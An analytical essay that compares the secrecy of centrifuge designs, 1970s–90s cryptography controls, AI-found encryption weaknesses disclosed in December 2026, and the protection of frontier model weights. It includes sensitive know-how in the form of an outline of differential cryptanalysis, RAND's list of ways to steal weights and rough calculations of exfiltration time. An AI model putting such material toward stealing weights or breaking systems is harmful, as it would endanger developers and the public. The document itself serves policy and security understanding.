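The Manhattan Project considered centrifuges but set them aside because of technical problems, and built much bigger plants that used other methods. According to *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), early American enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s a small team could run a centrifuge plant for a weapons programme in one modest building. Such a plant uses little power and is easy to mistake for an ordinary workshop.

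American officials saw the danger early. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report to the commission in which Union Carbide judged that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant. The company thought even a relatively underdeveloped country could do it, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

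The knowledge was already spreading. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges. The Soviet Union, with the help of prisoners of war, had solved the problems that the Americans could not solve during the war. One of those prisoners, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, briefed the commission in Washington in early 1957, after his release. The National Security Archive recounts that officials worried that classifying their own research would be pointless if Dutch and West German work stayed open. An understanding on secrecy took effect in 1960.

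### Khan at Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco by treaty to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Its Dutch plant was at Almelo, and one of its contractors was FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. Khan, who had studied in West Berlin and Delft and held a Belgian doctorate in metallurgy, joined FDO in 1972.

How he got access to secret documents is not entirely clear. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file on the affair that gives two versions. In one, Khan's clearance went no higher than "restricted", and FDO gave him secret work through a misunderstanding. In the other, he had clearance for secret material, but a Dutch security officer failed to tell the joint body that had to approve any employee from outside the three countries. The officer had to retire early. In both versions, Britain and West Germany had no chance to object.

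Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several days in a part of the Almelo site known as the "brain box". Someone saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home to translate with his wife's help. He also asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him.

The British file contains no sign that Khan took the job to spy. India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have changed his mind, and he is said to have written to Pakistan's prime minister that year to offer his services. Dutch officials, like the British officials who cleared Klaus Fuchs, had assumed that they needed to check a person's loyalty only once. Their vetting was also meant to show whether someone could keep official secrets, not to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they assumed that anyone who passed could also see information useful for making a bomb.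 They may not yet have thought of Pakistan as a country that wanted one.

### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, suspected Khan. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an internal review of how the state had treated Veerman, accepts that in 1975 he made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company to report a foreign colleague. He spoke to a director's secretary, and the ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager, but only in general terms, because he knew Khan and the manager got on well.

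By October 1975 others had become suspicious of Khan, partly because of how he behaved at a nuclear trade fair in Basel. FDO took him off centrifuge work, but nobody arrested him, and around the end of the year he left for Pakistan. Veerman gave the company's directors a detailed account only in September 1976, with an officer of the Dutch security service present.

Veerman's warnings would have been more useful for stopping what Khan did next. In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking him to photograph secret items, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the security service that someone at FDO had said the letter would be dangerous for the company if the police got it, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. FDO had reason to be nervous, since it later faced a criminal investigation over parts it had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request.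 It dismissed Veerman in 1978, and in 2020 the Dutch authority for whistleblowers found that his reports had probably been a reason.

Veerman also said that the security service and police had questioned him about thirty times and pressed him to keep quiet. The ministry found records of only three conversations with the service and no evidence of intimidation, but it searched more than forty years later, after the criminal file on Khan had disappeared.

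Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Netherlands had failed to arrest Khan because the Americans had twice asked it to leave him alone. The justice minister replied that no source supported this, according to a 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Lubbers's claim is hard to rule out without the missing file, but a company that wanted to protect its business and a security service that thought the matter minor would be enough to explain the failure.

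The Dutch government also kept the leak from its partners. In January 1980 a British MP asked Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had said nothing to Britain and West Germany "for four long years" (Hansard, 1980). A German television channel had made the case public in 1979. An official Dutch inquiry that year found that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo, 1980-1989, Strafrecht* describes how the government gave parliament an edited report that omitted this finding and released the original only in December 2005.

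In November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group, the charge concerned two letters asking a former colleague for information, not the original theft. An appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had sent the summons to the wrong address, and they never prosecuted him again.

### Buying the parts

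Khan got a design from the documents and bought much of what he needed to build it. Pakistan ordered 6,200 specially made steel tubes from a Dutch firm according to the British file, or 6,500 according to a 1980 US embassy cable. Khan visited the firm's factory and kept travelling to the Netherlands for years.

One of Khan's main suppliers was Henk Slebos, a friend from his student days in Delft. Slebos had worked for another Urenco contractor, which fired him in 1976 after Urenco complained that he kept turning up in places where he had no business. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) quotes him as saying that he delivered "the whole range from electronics to the construction materials", all of it legal to trade. Slebos told a court that he had regularly supplied Khan's project from early 1977. His former boss, Nico Zondag, once warned security staff at Urenco's Dutch branch that Slebos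 was about to fly to Pakistan with centrifuge drawings in a suitcase. According to Zondag, they asked him why he didn't go along and grab the suitcase.

Even with the stolen designs and European parts, Pakistan needed roughly ten years to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. By most estimates it reached that point around the mid-1980s. It first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a few weeks after India had tested again, so the test date is a poor guide to when Pakistan could have built a bomb.

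Khan then turned his purchasing network into a sales network. Its customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he also offered help to Iraq. Some of the centrifuges on sale were based on Dutch designs, and a faster type was based on the German machine whose documents he had translated. In October 2003 the authorities seized the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya. Two months later Libya publicly gave up its nuclear programme. In early 2004 Khan confessed on television and took all the blame. President Musharraf pardoned him and confined him to his house.

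Slijper plausibly argues that a trial could have embarrassed powerful people in Pakistan and abroad. How much the Pakistani government knew remains disputed. It is hard to believe that one man could have shipped equipment out of a secret military programme for years without anyone in authority noticing.

### What the stolen documents were worth

Fuchs had mostly given the Soviet Union a weapon design. Khan's documents dealt with making fissile material, the expensive part of a weapons programme, so in principle they were worth more to a poor country than a design.

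The work on tacit knowledge gives reason to doubt that the papers were worth so much by themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. But many of the laboratory's staff ended up working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. On this view, a centrifuge drawing leaves out much of what a builder has to know.

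Pakistan obtained some of the tacit knowledge along with the documents, so its program is a poor test of what the documents alone could do. Khan was a metallurgist who had spent three years among people who built centrifuges, and he kept writing to his old colleagues when he got stuck. Slebos brought experience from the same industry.

Iraq is a better test, because it started without such people. Its centrifuge programme began in 1987 with an old American design that had never been classified. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that by early 1988 Iraq was having trouble making the parts and running test machines, and it turned to a German company, H+H, for help. A co-owner of the firm said the help had begun more gradually than the Iraqis claimed. The design was also inefficient, so Iraq's trouble may not have come only from a lack of skill.

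In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by contrast, Scott Kemp concludes that almost any state could build a basic centrifuge of the 1960s type without foreign help and without materials that export controls could block. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge work in some twenty countries, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran, and used formerly secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

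Kemp's explanation is that the centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. The tools for making one were among the best in the world in the 1950s but commonplace by the 1980s.

His evidence is strong against the idea that centrifuges are too difficult for most countries, but weaker on how much foreign help matters to a country in a hurry. Several of the countries he counts as successes, such as Italy and Sweden, already had advanced industries. A country can also build a working centrifuge and still be far from running a plant full of them reliably enough to produce the uranium for a bomb.

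Kemp himself says that one part, managing a research programme, is still hard. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions. Libya had Khan's designs and ready-made equipment but never came close to building a bomb. Pakistan started with less ready-made equipment but had capable engineers and a government that kept paying for the work.

Pakistan could probably have enriched uranium without Khan, but more slowly, much as Union Carbide had predicted. If Kemp is right, one Dutch MP went too far in the 2006 parliamentary debate by saying that Pakistan had the bomb thanks to Khan's spying. Nobody has a good estimate of how many years Khan saved.

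### What has limited the spread since

Secrecy could do little more once Khan had the designs, because governments could not take back what he knew. Controls on materials and equipment still had some effect, since a weapons programme has to keep buying things and any purchase can reveal it. The best example is the seizure of the *BBC China*, which was carrying equipment to Libya. That equipment was worth much more to Libya than another set of drawings, and its seizure helped expose the whole network. Governments that restrict access to chips hope for the same effect on AI.

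But exporters evaded the controls for decades. Dutch authorities caught Slebos exporting illegally to Pakistan in 1983, and he received only a fine. In 2005, after further exports, a court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020), an analysis of millions of trade records, found 46 businesses and other bodies at high risk of illicitly buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme, on top of more than 100 that governments had already listed. Export controls probably make a programme slower and more expensive, especially for a state that can't make good substitutes, but they haven't stopped a determined and competent buyer like Pakistan.

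Inspections have a mixed record too. After the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had unusually wide powers to search Iraq, but Iraq still hid a great deal. According to exportcontrols.info, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents and enough material for over a thousand centrifuges only after a senior general, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995. Inspectors can make it much harder to run a large programme openly, but they may need a defector or an intelligence tip to find a small one. Kemp thinks centrifuges are especially hard to detect.

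States' own decisions probably explain more. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp points out that most countries that developed centrifuges never built a weapon. He thinks many valued good relations with the United States and other trading partners more than a bomb, particularly if nobody was threatening them. In 2007, nine states had nuclear weapons, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had warned that another 20 or 30 could develop them in a very short time.

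Export controls and inspections may still have been useful. They partly determine how long a bomb would take and whether others would find out, which a government also considers when deciding whether to seek one. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, welcomed Kemp's study but doubted that it would settle an argument that has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

Kemp would put more effort into reducing the threats that make governments want nuclear weapons, and into making the weapons less prestigious. He expects this to be hardest with isolated states. Italy and Sweden had alliances or trade to protect, but North Korea had little of either to lose, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

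## Government attempts to control cryptography research

Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, is probably the closest precedent for AI, because people outside government developed much of it, as mathematics and software that ordinary businesses wanted. It needs little more than a computer, whereas a country that wants centrifuges has to buy steel tubes and motors, which other governments can watch for. From the 1970s the US government tried to restrain cryptography research with export law, secrecy orders and requests for cooperation.

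### Public-key encryption

Older ciphers use one key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people have to share that key before they can write to each other. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone may know the first, which scrambles messages, but only the owner has the second, which unscrambles them. In RSA, the best-known system, the owner picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33. The owner also publishes an exponent, here 3, and keeps another one secret, here 7, which anyone who knows the primes can easily calculate. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys use primes about 300 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor their product.

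### How long two secrets lasted

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was the first to discover public-key encryption. In January 1970 James Ellis showed that it was possible in principle, but he couldn't find the mathematics to do it. Clifford Cocks, who had just joined the agency, found what is essentially RSA in November 1973. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method by which two people can agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but said nothing publicly until 1997.

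Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea of public-key cryptography and Williamson's method in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA in April 1977.

The second secret was a way of breaking codes that is now called differential cryptanalysis. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. The designers knew of the attack. An attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages, with the same difference between the two messages in every pair, and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. In an ideal cipher every difference would be about equally likely. If some differences turn up too often, the attacker can use the pattern to work out parts of the key.

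The NSA knew about the attack too. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the team had known of it by 1974 and had built DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then in Israel, rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990.

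| Secret | Found in secret | Found by outsiders | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1976 | nearly 7 years |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | about 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | about 1990 | about 16 years |

The first figure overstates GCHQ's lead. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had much the same idea in 1974 but struggled to interest anyone in it.

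As far as anyone knows, no spy or leaker was involved in any of these cases. All four secrets ended through independent rediscovery, which better security at the agencies could not have prevented. The attack probably stayed secret longest because few people outside the agencies were studying how to break this kind of cipher in the 1970s, while the spread of computer networks gave many people a reason to want public-key encryption. By that reasoning, secrets about training AI models should not last long, because many well-paid people are looking for the same things.

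IBM wouldn't explain the design of DES, and this secrecy also led critics to suspect the NSA of planting a weakness in it. Biham and Shamir found that the unexplained parts made the cipher stronger against their attack. The critics had better reason to worry about the key, which the NSA had wanted to be short.

### Export law and secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of the new papers. He warned that cryptography came under the government's arms export rules, so researchers might need a licence to publish abroad or speak at an international conference. Meyer worked for the NSA but didn't say so, and the agency said he had acted on his own.

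The letter frightened people for a while. MIT briefly stopped sending out the RSA paper, which thousands of *Scientific American* readers had requested. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him but might not be able to protect his students, including Merkle. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself while they stood beside him.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private researchers from disclosing their ideas would be unconstitutional, because it would be a prior restraint. *The Progressive* raised the same objection a year later in the hydrogen bomb case. But the opinion didn't change the rules, and the public learned of it only in 1980.

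The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in it. An inventor who disobeys risks two years in prison.

In April 1978 two applicants received such orders at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Davida's university protested, and newspapers reported on both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic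 error.

The law applies only to people who seek a patent, so Davida could have avoided it by publishing a paper instead. It is also poorly suited to research that crosses borders. In 1987 the Army obtained an order on a method of proving one's identity that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and already lectured on. The government soon withdrew that order too. The Act still has a large effect in other fields. More than 5,000 secrecy orders were in force each year in the 2010s, most of them on inventions the public has never heard of.

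### Inman's case for voluntary review

Inman thought the public debate had ignored the harm that publishing research could do. Foreign governments could read about better ciphers and adopt them, and the NSA would lose intelligence. A paper might also reveal how to break a cipher the United States itself relied on, and nobody could take the information back afterwards. He said in 1978 that he would like powers similar to those the government had over atomic research, which was secret from the moment it was created. In a speech the following January, he proposed legal limits on a small core of cryptographic information.

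Academics opposed a law, so a study group of university representatives and the NSA sought a milder alternative. In 1981 it recommended that authors send papers to the NSA before publication for a trial period. The agency could ask for changes and had to explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors were free to ignore it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that publication did harm and that protecting civilian computers required open research.

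Inman was right that publishing would help foreigners protect their messages, but it also helped banks, and later ordinary internet users, who needed the same protection. An agency whose job is to read other people's messages is badly placed to weigh that benefit against the intelligence it would lose.

Some authors did send in their papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. But one unwilling person could defeat the system. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox, where Merkle by then worked, not to publish his paper on new ciphers. John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, obtained a copy that had gone out for review and posted it on the internet.

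### Export controls and Bernstein's lawsuit

By the 1990s the government had mostly given up on controlling papers and concentrated on software. The export rules still classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could easily get permission to sell a weak version abroad, usually with keys of 40 binary digits, or bits, so Netscape offered a 128-bit web browser at home and a 40-bit one to most foreigners. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days by trying the possibilities on computers at his institute.

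Export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. The State Department let anyone export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code (the human-readable form of a program) for several ciphers, but refused permission to export that code on a floppy disk. Prosecutors spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet. They dropped the case in 1996. His supporters later exported PGP as printed books and scanned the pages into computers in Europe.

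Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, a type of program that anyone could export, into a cipher, which required an export licence. In 1992 he asked whether he could publish it, and the State Department told him he would need an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the judge's decision by two to one.

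The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Companies could now sell most encryption products to most countries after a technical review, and open-source programmers only had to notify the government. Bernstein's lawsuit ended in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him. By then, another appeals court had agreed that source code is protected speech, but the Supreme Court never took up the question.

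The reasoning in Bernstein doesn't carry over easily to AI models, although the case is often cited as proof that the government can't restrict them. The panel relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It left open whether the same protection covers object code, the version that a machine runs. Model weights look more like object code than source code.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change. American companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors, and good cryptographers worked in many countries. In October 2000 the US government itself chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

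### What control achieved

The export rules probably kept many people outside the United States using encryption the NSA could break for several more years. How much intelligence the NSA gained from this is still secret. The rules also discouraged companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products, since they would have had to maintain two versions.

Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak "export" keys of the 1990s, because developers had never removed the option from the software.

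The government had much less success controlling research than exports. It delayed some papers by weeks and two patent applications by a few months. Companies had obeyed the export rules to protect their foreign sales, but academics mostly wanted to publish and had a constitutional right to do so. AI companies have products to sell and secrets they want to keep anyway, so they resemble Netscape and IBM more than academics like Davida.

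### The undisclosed discoveries of December 2026

Much of the internet's security still depends on RSA or on elliptic curves, a public-key method with shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has approved post-quantum replacements based on different mathematics. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an order by President Trump in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to convert the rest.

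In late November rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to break widely used encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. An unreleased version of its model Claude had found a quantum attack theoretically faster than earlier ones, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Cryptographers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A review group of 21 independent cryptographers advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards.

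Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the government, and the news leaked a little early. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder, said he had been briefed and posted a scrambled version of the paper's title. Someone had worked out the title by the next morning.

The more important discoveries were separate from the lattice papers and remain unpublished. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government of new findings affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. In a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official confirmed that the warning did not concern the lattice papers.

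#### How urgent?

The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their conversion immediately. On the same day, it joined two other agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), published in The Korea Herald, Reuters said it could not reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a better method. Military secrets that must be kept for decades are therefore at risk well before bank accounts are.

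Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call to convert. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he could not give all the details but advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A day before the announcement, he had told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that any such result would have to go to "critical parties" first so that they could prepare.

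IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reported that Cloudflare then moved its deadline for full conversion from 2029 to 2027. That is a stronger signal than a post on X, though Cloudflare also stood to gain from the alarm. Its shares rose 15% in a day, according to Landymore's *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”* (2026). Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by as much as 14%.

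On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They planned to convert their own systems by mid-2027, several years early. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that people did not need to hoard food.

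#### What remains unknown

As of 5 December no official had said which systems were affected or how much easier they had become to break. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove that someone might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers can call a system "broken" even when an attack is still far from practical. Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. But the NSA's guidance doesn't say that any of these algorithms is broken, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Cybernews for *No longer a drill* that the claim about 256-bit curves was still a hypothesis.

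It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, the discovery stayed with one company for months at most, compared with more than three years for RSA. If they found different ones, there may be several more to find.

The NSA may have known already. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, an account of the episode, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) points out that only people with access to classified information can say. If the agency knew and kept quiet so that it could read foreign messages, as it kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis, everyone else lost years in which they could have converted gradually, though no evidence shows that the agency did this.

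Soghoian understands that the people briefed are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they talk. It is not public whether they are bound by a law, a contract or only a promise.

#### A comparison with the physicists

The nuclear physicists who censored themselves from 1939 to 1942 had also made a dangerous discovery outside government. They had trouble getting anyone in Washington to take charge, and their first plan failed because one French laboratory refused to join. In 2026 the government was involved early, and keeping the details private required only two companies, both of which already had reasons to guard their research. Neither company had to give up much scientific credit, which had been the physicists' main worry.

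The physicists could simply stop publishing, although Georgy Flerov noticed that they had. The companies also had to warn the public, because a weakness in encryption is harmful until millions of people replace their software, and they won't do that without a warning. Every rival learns from the warning that there is something to find, and advice on what to replace first suggests where to look. Valsorda formed his guess in only a few hours, using a public document.

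On the other hand, this secret only has to last until most important systems have changed over. If the weakness stayed secret for as long as RSA did, counting from late 2026, others would find it in the first half of 2030, before the original federal deadline for even the most important systems. If it lasted as long as differential cryptanalysis, they would find it around 2042. The shorter period seems the better guide, and even that may be too long, because two companies found weaknesses within months and other developers will soon have models as capable as theirs. The joint statement concedes that American laboratories are not the only ones. Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

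A rival could also steal the methods instead of rediscovering them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raised this possibility because attackers had recently shown that AI companies can be hacked. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

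## How well AI companies keep their secrets

The companies whose models found the weaknesses in encryption also have to guard those models. There is no public evidence that a state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. But AI companies have lost chip designs, source code and a great many model outputs, and Anthropic admits that its defences are not good enough to keep out the most capable states.

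### Model weights

RAND (2024), a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, about how to protect AI models' weights. It listed 38 ways to steal weights. Most are familiar from other industries, such as exploiting flaws in software, stealing passwords, tampering with equipment before delivery, bribing employees and getting the attackers' own people hired. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Their biggest disagreement was over what the most capable states can do.

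RAND judged eight of the methods feasible only for states or attackers of similar ability. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company's defences should stop:

| Level | Strongest attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur, or a better attacker trying many targets at random |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a modest effort |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
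| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers |
| 5 | A leading state that makes the theft a top priority |

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says a level 5 attacker might have more than a thousand people and spend years on one target. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against such an attacker, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install.

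On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A Reuters story in Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that the companies "are not even fully" at level 3.

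Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, but in August Anthropic had written in its own risk report that sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no leading developer met that standard. OpenAI told the Financial Times that protecting its models was a core priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

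Two unnamed sources are weak evidence of the exact level, but Anthropic's admission is good evidence that a capable state could probably break in. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, also guessed that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4.

The publicly known leaks of model weights were much less sophisticated. RAND counts one certain case of a leading model leaking permanently, and arguably a second. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both developers had given copies to outsiders. RAND therefore recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them.

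### Copying the file and using it

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. There are eight bits in a byte, so a connection that carries a gigabit a second would transfer it in

t = (8 × 10¹² bits) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours.

RAND suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about three months. But a company that sells access to its model has to send out answers. If its customers receive a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, the company needs 32 megabits a second. A thief who somehow had the whole connection could then copy the weights in about three days. Theft from a busy service would still be possible, but the limit would give the company much longer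 to notice it.

The thief would then need chips to run the model. A terabyte of weights would take up at least 13 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a criminal group could rent that many. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the same amount.

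Thirteen chips can serve only a limited number of users at once. A state would need large data centres to run the stolen model for its whole army or economy, and would need them even more to train a better one. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years. If it took 5,000, repeating the training on 13 similar chips would take almost 400 years. Even after a theft, American limits on chip exports therefore restrict how widely a rival can use the model and how quickly it can build the next one.

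The thief would need some engineers too, but probably not the people who trained the model. RAND thinks the thief's engineers could work out the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, from the weights. Many engineers already know how to run large open-weight models. Libya, by contrast, could do little with the centrifuges it bought from A. Q. Khan. The stolen model would come without the safeguards and monitoring that the company applies to its customers. The main drawback for the thief is that the model would soon be out of date.

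### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved designs for the machines that train models. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer.

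Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the firm said it had experience with Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors on stage in Beijing (The Wire China, 2026). While he was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

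Google had recorded the evidence of Ding's uploads all along, but nobody had noticed what it meant. According to the indictment, Google questioned him in early December 2023 about a new upload he had made from China. He said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month, having just downloaded the earlier material to his own computer. Google then learned about the Beijing pitch, searched its records and found the old uploads, some nineteen months after the first one.

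Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, and later increased the charges to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Wire China reports that they alleged he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, several times the number that the Justice Department said the trial evidence showed. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. The department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

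On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage counts against Ding, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not show such intent or knowledge during the period of the uploads, which ended in April 2023. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China catch up in computing power, only in late 2023.

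In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison for the remaining counts, each of which carried up to ten years. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding also had to pay about $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

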